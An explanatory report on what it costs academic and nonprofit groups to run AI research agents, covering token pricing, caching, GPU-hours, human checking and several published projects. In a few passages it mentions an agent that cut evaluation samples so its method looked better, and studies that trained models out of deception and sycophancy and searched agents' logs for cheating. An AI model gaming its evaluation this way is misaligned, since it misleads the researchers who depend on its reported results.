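# The cost of running AI research agents on academic and nonprofit budgets

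## What you pay for when you run a research agent

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can work on a research task over many steps with little human help. The language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text and produces text. The tools are ordinary software, such as a command line, a file editor or a search engine for papers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the abilities such an agent needs: searching the literature, forming a hypothesis, writing and running experiment code, analysing the results, writing them up, and detecting failed experiments and retrying them with different settings.

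The companies that offer the strongest models charge for the text a model reads and writes, and the agent's experiments need processors that must be bought, rented or borrowed. People also have to set the task and check the results. An agent run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from first prompt to last output. A run can last minutes or days, and whoever started it pays whether or not it succeeds.

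### One project, step by step

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a project at University College Dublin that used every kind of resource a research agent needs. The agent had to design an image classifier, starting from a vision transformer, a common type of neural network for recognising pictures, without the usual mechanism for comparing different parts of an image. The two researchers wrote the brief, set the limits and stepped in at a few turning points, but the agent chose the experiments.

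In each pass through its loop, the agent read its log of past experiments and, once the researchers had switched on literature access, could search for relevant papers. It proposed a single change to the network, edited the code, and wrote down what it was about to try and why. Then it submitted a training job to the university's shared computing cluster and stopped. Training is the slow part, in which the network adjusts its internal numbers using a large set of example pictures. A typical run took about two and a half hours, and the longest took six days. When the job ended, a small script restarted the agent, which read the accuracy, logged it, and kept or undid the change.

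Much of this was routine. Early on, the agent raised the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is, and accuracy went up. It then changed a different setting, which made the results worse, so it changed it back. It raised the learning rate again for a smaller gain, then once more, and accuracy fell. Two of these four experiments were worth keeping. The agent continued this way for roughly a hundred experiments over ten weeks.

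The project required tokens, experiment compute, human time and waiting. Safdar and Saadeldin roughly estimate that the agent used tens of millions of tokens, the units in which providers meter text. Experiment compute, the processor time used for training, came to about 2,400 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processor, the chip on which most machine learning runs.) Besides planning, people spent one to two hours a day watching for trouble during the active phases. Training and the queue for the shared cluster together took up about 90% of the ten weeks, and the model provider's cap on tokens sometimes also stalled the agent.

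A surplus of one of these resources does not easily make up for a shortage of another. A lab may have plenty of processors but no money for tokens, or it may have both but nobody free to read the results.

### Why an agent reads so much

A token is a chunk of text, on average about four characters or three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A 7,500-word paper is about 10,000 tokens long. Providers price each type of token separately. Input tokens are the text that goes into the model. Output tokens are the text it generates, and they cost more because the model has to produce them one at a time (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*). Output also includes the reasoning that many models generate before they answer, which the user pays for but may never see.

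The API price is the published pay-as-you-go rate for each type of token. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, and an agent can use it where a person would use a chat window. API prices are an imperfect guide to what a job will cost, because two models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens and write answers of very different lengths.

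In the plainest use of a chatbot, one question goes in, one answer comes out, and the user pays for each once. An agent makes a fresh request to its model at every step. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The software sends the model a prompt that contains the instructions, a list of the available tools and the task.
2. The model replies either with a final answer or with a request to use a tool, for example a command to run.
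3. If the reply is a tool request, the software runs the command and adds both the request and its result to the end of the prompt.
4. The software sends the whole prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until a reply arrives with no tool request in it.

Each request in this design stands alone, so it has to repeat everything the model needs: the brief, the papers opened so far, the code, the error messages, and the model's earlier replies. This accumulated text is called the context.

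Suppose an agent's opening prompt is 10,000 tokens long and each step adds 1,000. The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 11,000 at the second, and 109,000 at the hundredth. Over the hundred steps it reads 5.95 million tokens, although the finished record is only about 110,000 tokens long. If the agent stopped after fifty steps, the model would read about 1.7 million. Doubling the number of steps more than triples the reading because the model rereads all the earlier steps at each new one.

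Providers reduce this cost with caching. As OpenAI explains in its developer documentation, a provider can store the intermediate results a model computes while processing text and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. The provider then bills the repeated part as cached input tokens, at a steep discount. In the invented example, all but 109,000 of the 5.95 million tokens could qualify, so the bill depends heavily on the size of the discount. Bolin points out that caching makes the model's computation grow in proportion to the length of the run rather than to its square. The user still pays something for every re-read token, though, and Bai and colleagues found that input drove the cost of coding agents even with caching on.

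The discount also expires if the stored text goes unused for too long. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation for its Claude models gives a default lifetime of five minutes, which restarts each time a request uses the text. OpenAI's default for its recent models is at least thirty minutes. A training job of two and a half hours can outlast both. The first step after it may cost the full input rate for the entire context, or somewhat more, because both companies add a surcharge for storing text. Both also sell longer storage at a higher surcharge.

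Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one request, counting both input and output. As a run nears that limit, the agent's software usually compacts the record by replacing the older parts with a summary. The shorter record is cheaper to re-read, but Anthropic warns users of its agent software that specific instructions from early in a session may not survive the summary. The rewritten text also no longer matches what the provider has stored. In Dublin, the agent's research log eventually grew too long for the model to use well, and the agent had to write a digest of its findings to read alongside it.

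Nobody can know in advance how many steps a run will take, so it makes sense to set a cap. Anthropic's software lets users limit the number of steps or the dollars spent. Spending can go slightly over the dollar limit because the software can calculate a reply's cost only after the reply arrives. A single agent can overshoot by up to the price of its last reply, and any helper agents still running at that point can add to the excess.

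### Experiments, people and queues

Experiment compute is billed separately, often by a different supplier. Two processors used for three hours count as six GPU-hours, whatever the processors are, so the unit is crude. The Dublin cluster had chips from several generations, and Safdar and Saadeldin added up the hours without adjusting for the differences.

GPU time and elapsed time need separate budgets. *TasteVal* (2026), a test that compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, allows each agent run 40 GPU-hours on a single H100, a powerful data-centre chip, and 120 hours of elapsed time. Using the full GPU allowance on one chip takes 40 hours, which leaves 80 hours for reading, coding and deciding what to try next.

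The model need not cost anything while a training job runs. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, a practical guide from the Zuse Institute Berlin, report a session of more than twenty hours that used a modest number of tokens because the agent spent most of it waiting for training runs. This saving depends on the set-up, because if the software calls the model every few minutes to check whether the job has finished, each call sends the full context through the model again. Safdar and Saadeldin banned such checks. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes a system that monitors its jobs with the operating system's process checks and makes no calls to the model until training ends.

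Universities and public computing centres often grant researchers processor time instead of selling it. Such a grant, called a compute allocation, is an amount of time on a particular machine that the holder usually cannot turn into money. It can cover training jobs but cannot buy tokens from OpenAI or Anthropic. API credits are prepaid or donated money that the holder can spend only on one provider's models.

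A research group can avoid this division by using an open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Some developers publish them, so a group can download the model and run it on its own or rented hardware, including an allocation if the rules permit. The group then needs more GPU-hours but pays no provider for tokens. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* notes that publication is a matter of degree, since a developer may release the weights with little documentation or under a restrictive licence. Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access.

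Human time is the easiest cost to leave out of a budget because it is paid through salaries, not invoices. Zimmer and colleagues rank the uses of AI in research by how much work the researcher hands over, from none, to asking a chatbot questions, to using an agent that runs its own experiments for hours or days. Even at the top of that scale, the researcher still has to steer the work and check that the results are correct and new. In one case their guide describes, an agent cut the number of samples in an evaluation to save time, which happened to make its method look better than competing methods. The Dublin agent sometimes mistook queued jobs for running ones and misinterpreted results. A well-written report can contain errors like these, and finding them takes someone who knows the field.

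An agent also has to wait when it reaches a rate limit, which is a provider's cap on how much a customer may use in a given period. OpenAI limits requests and tokens, per minute and per day. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists separate caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. When the agent reaches any of these caps, the provider refuses the next request and can state how long to wait before trying again.

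OpenAI applies these limits to an organisation or project, not to each user, so two students who run agents on one lab account can slow each other down. It also raises an organisation's limits automatically as its total purchases of credits grow, which generally leaves new and small customers with the lowest limits. A small group's agent can therefore sit idle even when there is money in the account.

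University clusters also cause delays. In Dublin, queue times varied enormously and were often the longest part of an experiment. The cluster's rules also limited the agent to two processors per job, even in the final, largest phase.

### Who pays, and with what

How much each cost matters depends on who is paying. A doctoral student may have free use of a university cluster and plenty of time, but little money for tokens. A university group with a grant has more money but must follow its funder's rules on what it can buy. A nonprofit that works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, may have more freedom in how it spends but no cluster, in which case it pays for GPU-hours as well as tokens.

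A frontier AI company, one of the few firms that train the most capable models, by contrast supplies its own researchers with tokens. They do not have to pay the API price or wait behind other customers unless the company requires it. Their work still costs the company something, because the processors they use cannot serve paying customers at the same time.

Anyone who sets or judges such a budget needs to know how much research labour it buys and what limits that labour first. The simplest unit of labour is the agent-hour, which is one agent working for one hour. Eight agent-hours make an agent-workday. The unit is rough because one agent may spend the hour reading papers and rewriting code while another waits for a training job to finish, and their token bills will be very different.

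## Working out the token bill for one run

Three numbers largely determine how much text a model reads during an agent run: the length of the opening prompt (S tokens), the number of steps (n), and the number of tokens each step adds to the context (d). The model reads S tokens at the first step, S + d at the second, S + 2d at the third, and S + (n − 1)d at the last. Together these come to:

total input = nS + d × n(n − 1)/2

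The first term is the opening prompt, which the model reads n times. The second is everything the run adds after that, and it grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. The opening prompt therefore accounts for most of the total in a short run and very little of it in a long one.

### The example run

An example agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and background reading. It works for 200 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens, of which the model writes 400 and the tools return 600. The model reads the opening prompt at every step, which comes to 200 × 20,000 = 4 million input tokens. It also reads the tokens added by all earlier steps, which comes to 1,000 × 200 × 199/2 = 19.9 million. In total, the model reads 23.9 million tokens and writes 80,000, or about 300 tokens read for every token written.

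OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Without caching, the example run would cost $191.20 for input and $3.20 for output, or $194.40 in total.

Caching splits the input into new text and re-reads. Each token counts as new text once, which makes 20,000 + 199 × 1,000 = 219,000 tokens. The remaining 23,681,000 are re-reads. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for new text that it stores for thirty minutes, which is 25% more than its ordinary input price, and $0.40 per million for re-reads.

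| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, with storage | 219,000 | $10.00 | $2.19 |
| Re-read input | 23,681,000 | $0.40 | $9.47 |
| Output | 80,000 | $40.00 | $3.20 |
| Total | | | $14.86 |

Caching cuts the bill by 92%, but re-reading is still the largest item, and its cost still grows with the square of the number of steps. A 400-step run would cost about $45.50, three times as much as a 200-step run.

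### Prices in December 2026

The next table repeats the calculation for four closed models. Prices are in dollars per million tokens and come from OpenAI's price list, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. GPT-6.2 Sol is OpenAI's cheaper alternative to Astra. The storage price for Fable 5.2 is inferred from Anthropic's *Pricing*, a slightly older page that sets five-minute storage at 1.25 times the input price.

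| Model | New input | New input, with storage | Re-read input | Output | Example run without caching | Example run with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 | $194.40 | $10.13 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 | $0.40 | $40 | $194.40 | $14.86 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | no extra fee | $0.20 | $20 | $97.20 | $7.21 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 | $48.60 | $3.72 |

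Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same advertised prices, but the example run costs about a third less on Fable because Fable charges half as much for re-reading. Gemini 4 Carbon's advertised prices are half of Fable's, but the run costs only 29% less than on Fable. For long agent runs, the re-read price deserves at least as much attention as the two advertised prices.

These figures will go out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 for new input, $1 for re-reads and $50 for output on GPT-6 Astra, its best model at the time. The example run would have cost $243 without caching and about $30 with it, so the cached bill for OpenAI's top model halved within about two months. Prices can also rise. Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon at half price until the end of November, and from January 12, 2027 it will charge a storage fee on two cheaper Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen. A budget for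 a full year should include the date of its prices.

Much cheaper models exist. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10, $0.01 and $0.50, which would bring the example run down to about 30 cents. But this estimate is based on the same 200 steps, and the number of steps varies by model. OpenAI reports that in several evaluations GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than earlier models, despite its higher token prices, because it wrote far fewer tokens. A weak model may also fail to finish the task.

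### What pushes the bill up or down

The $10 and $15 totals assume that the stored text never expires, which is unlikely for an agent that waits on training jobs. The average prompt in the example run is 119,500 tokens long, so each expiry adds about $1.17 on Fable 5.2, and ten expiries would more than double the bill.

Longer storage can cost less than letting the text expire and processing it again. OpenAI sells twelve-hour storage for GPT-6.2 Astra at $20 per million tokens. Using it throughout would raise the cost of the example run from $14.86 to $17.05, which is cheaper than letting the text expire twice. Anthropic's longer option costs twice the input price and lasts one hour, so the text would expire during the typical two-and-a-half-hour training job in the Dublin project. Some older prices also depend on how long the text is stored. In August 2026, Google charged $4.50 per million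 stored tokens per hour for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or about 54 cents an hour for a prompt of average length in the example run.

Every large provider used to charge extra for long prompts. Willison (2026) noted in March that Anthropic had dropped its surcharge, while OpenAI and Google still charged more for prompts above 272,000 tokens on GPT-5.4 and 200,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The example run ends with a prompt of 219,000 tokens, so its last 19 steps would cross Google's threshold. In September OpenAI charged double its normal input price and one and a half times its normal output price for long prompts on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's November list shows a single set of rates for GPT-6.2. Google's list also has one rate for each Gemini 4 model, and Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a developer's guide, describes Gemini 4 Argon's price as flat at any length. Google's page still has a general note about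 higher rates above 200,000 tokens, though, so a group planning very long prompts should check its first invoice.

Material the agent reads early in a run adds more to the bill than material it reads late, because the model re-reads it more times. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte PDF of a research paper takes up about 125,000 tokens, compared with roughly 10,000 for a typical paper's plain text. If an agent opens the PDF at step 20 of the example run, the model reads it 180 times. On Fable 5.2 that adds about $5.70 to a $10.13 bill, whereas the plain text would add 46 cents. Converting papers to text before the agent sees them is one of the easiest ways to save money, although it may lose figures and equations.

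Web searches and regional processing add smaller charges to the bill. Both OpenAI and Anthropic charge $10 per thousand web searches, on top of the cost of reading the results. A group whose data must stay in the United States pays 10% more for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI also charges 10% more for processing in a chosen region.

Batch processing lowers the price. The customer submits many requests at once, and the provider answers them when it has spare capacity. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output and lets customers combine this discount with caching. Google and OpenAI also list half-price rates. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI also offers 30% off requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight.

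An agent can rarely use the full batch discount, because each step depends on the reply to the one before. In the worst case, 200 steps with an eight-hour wait at each would take 67 days. Anthropic's hosted agent service offers no batch discount. Batches suit the parts of a project with independent requests. For example, reading 500 papers of 10,000 tokens each, one request per paper, would cost $40 in input on Fable 5.2 at the normal rate and $20 in a batch.

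### How much bills vary

The number of steps and their size, which the formula treats as known, depend on what the agent tries. In April 2026, Bai and colleagues at the University of Michigan, Stanford and several other institutions published measurements of this effect. They gave eight models the same agent software and 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. Each model tried each problem four times.

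On average, fixing a bug took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as answering a single question about a piece of code. Input made up most of the difference. Bai and colleagues broke down the bills for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that re-read input was the largest expense in every phase, from setup to final checks. The cost of re-reading rose steadily, and spending jumped when the agent opened a new file, ran tests or wrote a long script.

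Re-reading may make up a smaller share of bills today, because a re-read token on Fable 5.2 costs 2.5% of the normal input price, compared with the usual 10% for earlier Claude models. In the example run on Fable, re-reading accounts for 47% of the total and output for 32%. A group that wants to cut its bill therefore has to watch how much its agent writes as well as how much it reads.

In the study, the most expensive of four attempts by the same model at the same problem used, on average, about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the gap reached thirtyfold. The average is more useful for planning an ordinary week, and the extreme is a reason to set a cap. Costs also rise faster than the number of steps. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the example run would cost twice as much if it lasted about 310 steps instead of 200.

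Using more tokens often did not improve accuracy. For a given problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from China. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models could not reliably detect when a task was hopeless and stop.

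An agent's own forecast is a poor guide to the token bill. Bai and colleagues asked each agent to inspect the code and estimate how many tokens a fix would take before attempting it. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39 (1 is a perfect linear match, 0 is no linear relationship), for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Input tokens were usually harder to predict. Every model underestimated its use, and the input estimates hardly rose even when actual use ran into the millions. Making the forecast cost under 6% as much as the task itself for GPT-5.2, about a third as much for Sonnet 4.5, and more than twice as much for two older Claude models.

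Human judgement was not much better. SWE-bench Verified includes expert estimates of how long each fix would take a professional developer, and these matched token use only loosely. About 7% of the problems rated under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour, so a researcher who budgets by how hard a task looks will sometimes be badly wrong.

All of this concerns bug fixes, which are shorter and better defined than research. Research runs probably vary more, since the study found the most variation on the problems that used the most tokens.

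### Checking the formula against real projects

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese technology company Meituan and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, ran a test closer to research. They tested seven models on 36 tasks, such as developing a machine-learning model or speeding up code for graphics processors. An agent had 2 to 12 hours, depending on the task, to improve a working but deliberately poor starting solution. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs in the main comparison.

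The average run cost $89.90 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $16.50 with GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues calculated these costs from public prices and left out all cache discounts to compare models consistently. The figures should therefore match the uncached version of the formula.

The average GPT-5.5 run used 3.2 million tokens. Finout, a company that sells cost-tracking software, lists the model's price as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If nearly all the tokens were input, the bill would be a little over $16, which agrees with the reported cost. With the example run's opening prompt and step size, the formula gives $16.40 at 62 steps.

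If Opus 4.7 cost the same as its successor, Opus 4.8, which Finout lists at $5 and $25, the formula reaches $89.90 at about 170 steps. A run less than three times as long as the example could therefore account for a bill more than five times as large. This checks only the size of the bill, because the real prompts and steps surely differed from the example's. Still, it puts the example run in a realistic range for research tasks that last a few hours.

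A group that used caching would have paid much less than the published figures. At Anthropic's usual caching discount for models of that generation, the 170-step Opus run would cost about $12 if the cached text never expired. A grant application that budgets $89.90 for the run could therefore overestimate the cost by a factor of seven or eight.

The whole evaluation cost about $100,000 in model use. Li and colleagues give average costs for five of the seven models, and the main runs of those five come to only about $16,000. Much of the rest presumably went on further comparisons, in which they changed the agent software or gave agents notes from earlier attempts. A budget that covered only the main runs would have left out most of the spending.

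*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaLab, a research system from the bank Morgan Stanley in which several agents share the work. One explores the data, others build and check the test that will score the results, and a "strategist" then proposes experiments for "workers" to carry out. A full campaign of 50 experiments took around 40 hours. When the goal was to train a small language model, the campaign cost about $120 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, $150 with GPT-5.2 and $200 with Claude Opus 4.6, not including GPU costs.

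That is $2.40 to $4 per experiment, far less than the example run at the prices of the time. The cost is lower because no agent keeps the whole campaign in its context. Each worker gets a single job, such as writing the code for one experiment or analysing its results. The system records what it has learned in a short shared document, the "playbook", which every new worker reads.

The formula shows roughly how much this saves. Suppose each experiment needs two workers, and each worker starts with 20,000 tokens and takes 30 steps of 1,000 tokens. With caching, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a worker costs about $1.10, and the hundred workers in a campaign cost about $110. The strategist and the early phases would add to that, bringing the total close to what Hogan and colleagues report. If a single agent took the same 3,000 steps in one unbroken context,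 the bill would be about $2,300. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current models couldn't complete such a run, because the context would grow to 3 million tokens and their largest windows hold about 1 million.

AlphaLab also shows the risk of choosing a model by price. A campaign with the small model GPT-5.1-mini cost about $40 but produced no valid results. The model never coded the scoring measure correctly, and it identified the problem in its notes only after using up the budget.

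### Setting a budget

Neither the agent nor an expert can forecast the bill well, so the best guide is a few pilot runs on the real task, with the model and software that the project will use. Anthropic's interface returns separate counts of new, stored, re-read and output tokens with each reply. A group can use these counts to work out its own values for S, the length of the first prompt, and d, the average growth from one prompt to the next, in the formula. The counts also show whether caching works. If the number of re-read tokens stays near zero after the first few steps, something in the set-up is preventing reuse, and the run may cost more than ten times what it should.

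The average cost of the pilots can be misleading, because a few long runs pull it up and a small sample may contain none of them. If ten pilots cost $6, $8, $9, $10, $11, $12, $14, $17, $24 and $49, the average is $16, although seven of them cost less than that. A group that budgets $16 for its next run has a fair chance of running out of money before the run finishes. A budget of about $24 would be safer, since it would have covered nine of the ten pilots.

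The average cost matters more across many runs, since cheap runs offset expensive ones. Twenty runs at an average of $16 would cost $320, but this estimate holds only if the pilots gave a good estimate of the average and the later tasks are no harder. Setting aside $24 for each run, or $480 in total, leaves room for error in both assumptions. Even this margin is uncertain, because with ten pilots there is a 35% chance that all of them cost less than the true 90th percentile, the cost that only one run in ten exceeds.

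A hard cap on each run sets a known maximum for the total cost. If no run may spend more than $30, twenty runs cannot cost much more than $600. In the imaginary pilots, a $30 cap would have stopped only the $49 run. If the software counts steps instead of dollars, the formula can convert the cap. With the example run's prompt and step size, $30 on GPT-6.2 Astra pays for about 310 steps.

Some runs that hit the cap would have succeeded with a little more money. The results from Bai and colleagues suggest that this loss is usually modest, because the most expensive attempts at a problem were no more accurate than the moderately priced ones. It helps if the agent saves its code and a summary of its findings as it goes, so that a person can review a stopped run and decide whether to pay for more. Agents' own cost forecasts are too inaccurate to set a budget, but Bai and colleagues think they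 could flag tasks that are likely to be expensive, so that someone can approve those tasks before they run.

The remaining way to control the bill is to keep the context short. Suppose the agent in the example run stops after every 50 steps, writes a 5,000-token summary, and starts again with only its original prompt and the latest summary. Over the same 200 steps, the model reads about 9.9 million tokens instead of 23.9 million. Without caching, the cost on GPT-6.2 Astra falls from $194 to $83. With caching, the cost falls from $14.86 to $10.57 on GPT-6.2 Astra and from $10.13 to $8.66 on Fable 5.2.

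A fresh start saves less as re-reading gets cheaper. On Fable 5.2 it saves about $1.50 per run, and a summary that leaves out one failed experiment could easily cost more than that if the agent repeats the experiment. When Hogan and colleagues removed the playbook from AlphaLab, the workers had to rediscover known problems, and the best result of the campaign was 2.5% worse. For runs of a few hundred steps with working caches, a group might reasonably keep the full context. Summaries save much more when a run lasts thousands of steps, or when the cached text keeps expiring during long training jobs. The agent can write a summary just before it submits such a job, so that the group pays for only a short prompt when the agent resumes.

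## Adding experiments, repeated attempts and human checking

The token bill for one run is only the start of what a project costs. A fuller estimate is:

project cost = (tokens + experiment compute) × number of attempts + human hours × wage

The terms in brackets are the dollar costs of one attempt. Human time is a separate term because people write the brief and build the tests only once for all attempts, and they need to check closely only the results they intend to use. The wage should be the full cost of employing someone, including payroll taxes and benefits. At an assumed $60 an hour, a $15 run that takes a researcher two hours to check costs $135 in total.

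### Pricing the experiments

The estimated compute cost of experiments is the length of a typical job multiplied by the number of processors it uses, the number of jobs in an attempt and the hourly rental price per processor. An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The figure depends partly on how the price is measured. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones.

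Estimating from the median job can greatly understate the computing time a project needs. In the Dublin project, Safdar and Saadeldin count about 130 substantive training jobs. At the median length of two and a half hours, on one processor each, these would have used about 325 GPU-hours. The actual total was about 2,400, because of a few very long jobs and the two-processor jobs of the final phase. A budget should therefore use the average job instead, and price the long final runs separately.

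At the H100 price, 2,400 GPU-hours would cost about $7,100. The true cost was probably lower because the cluster had a mix of chips. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026), a rental company's guide, lists the older A100 at $1.35 an hour. At that price, the total would be about $3,200.

If "tens of millions" of tokens means 50 million, they would cost about $30 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices with caching as effective as in the example run, and about $400 without caching. One to two hours of supervision every weekday for ten weeks would add 50 to 100 hours, or $3,000 to $6,000 at $60 an hour. People and processors each cost thousands of dollars, compared with at most a few hundred for tokens. Safdar and Saadeldin do not claim that the arrangement was cheaper than a human researcher.

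Some projects need much more computing. OpenRSI, a research collaboration co-led by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and an Amazon lab, has published a preview of a benchmark in which agents try to improve on the recipes people use to build large models. Its three sample tasks cover image generation, pre-training (the long first stage, when a model learns from a large body of data) and post-training (the later stage that shapes its skills and behaviour).

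| Project | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin image classifier, whole project | about 2,400 | $7,100 |
| OpenRSI image generation, one run | 5,815 | $17,200 |
| OpenRSI pre-training, one run | 18,432 | $54,400 |
| OpenRSI post-training, one run | 20,864 | $61,500 |

One attempt at the post-training task costs more than eight Dublin projects combined. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs it examined. At this scale, the share would be higher.

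Testing ideas on small models can reduce costs. In the pre-training task, the agent designs an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, and tries it on models of increasing size. Training the smallest, with 550 million parameters, takes 17.6 GPU-hours, or about $52. Training the largest, with 2.5 billion parameters, takes 2,932 GPU-hours, or about $8,650. A group could therefore test more than 160 ideas on the smallest model for the price of one test on the largest, though an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

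### What Anthropic's agents cost

Anthropic has published cost figures for two projects in which agents worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a larger model on a small model's labels, which are often wrong, so that the larger model ends up better than the small one. The score measures how far the larger model gets from the small model's performance (0%) to the performance it would reach with correct labels (100%).

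Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. This includes tokens and model training, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study.

The figure covers the machine part of the formula for one team of agents. It leaves out the salaries of the researchers who built the test, and presumably also the cost of a second team of nine agents and the many trial runs during development. The human attempt took two people seven days, or 112 hours at eight hours a day, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its later study. At that rate, the agents recovered four times as much of the gap as the humans for about the same money.

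The value of the result is less clear. The agents' best method also worked on new data, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The runner-up worked in mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one idea, and they suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. Still, a team that had budgeted only the $18,000 would have had no money left for this test.

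*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of model misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that would remove it from a small open-weight model. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in API charges, compared with $150 an hour for the humans.

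The $4 an hour covers only an agent's tokens. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. They tested roughly 150 methods per fault, each with about half an hour of training on an H200, a chip with more memory than the H100. That comes to 75 GPU-hours, or $516 at the $6.88 an hour that EconoTimes reported in late November. If each agent kept a chip reserved throughout, the chip would cost more per hour than the tokens at that price. But H200 prices vary widely, and Mills listed one version at $3.62 an hour in October.

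Each trained model then went through three to five safety benchmarks and three tests of general ability, which take more processor time. Other Claude models surveyed the literature, checked every method's code before training, searched the logs for cheating and audited the winners in simulated conversations. The $4 appears to cover none of this. It also doesn't cover the people who chose the benchmarks and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate.

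With larger models, the $4 becomes a small part of the cost. In another experiment, twelve agents worked for a week with eight H100s each. This comes to 16,128 GPU-hours and about $47,600, or $23.60 per agent-hour, for the processors alone.

The drop from $22 in April to $4 in August therefore doesn't mean that automated research became five times cheaper, because the $22 includes model training and the $4 does not. The work also differed, since a training job could take up to two hours in April and about half an hour in August. The August agents also started a fresh session for every new method, which kept their token costs low.

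The hourly comparison between $4 and $150 is also unreliable, because the agents and the human researchers did different work. The humans had up to eight hours per idea, at a cost of up to $1,200, and could not test or revise it. The agents tested many ideas and kept the best. A full 48-hour search cost at least $1,476 in tokens and training, which is more than one human idea, even though the humans cost almost 40 times as much per hour. But the agents usually beat the best human idea within a working day, so a shorter search might have been enough. Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

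The August study also had more success with a production model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, close to the 72% of the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests that working directly on the target model is more reliable than carrying a method over from a small one, but few outside groups could do this because they would need access to an unreleased model.

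### How many attempts to pay for

The number of attempts needed depends on the success rate, which a group can only estimate roughly beforehand from pilot runs. If one attempt in four succeeds, the group needs four attempts on average to get a success, and eight for about a 90% chance of at least one.

That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but agents with the same brief often have the same idea. In the August study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach to training. Wen and colleagues got much better results when they gave each of their nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 70% of the gap.

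Giving agents different starting points doesn't always help. On one fault, Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea, and the team did no better than a team that chose its own direction. The extra variety disappeared after about 20 methods. Writing five different briefs takes about an hour, so it is still worth trying before paying for more attempts.

A long search can also keep costing money after its results stop improving. In the week-long experiment on Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, the agents found the winning method 80 hours before the end. They submitted 112 more models, but none was better. Those 80 hours used 7,680 GPU-hours, worth about $22,700. In the same experiment on a different model, though, the agents found the winning method only 15 hours before the end. A group can decide in advance to stop after a certain time without progress, but it will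 sometimes stop too soon.

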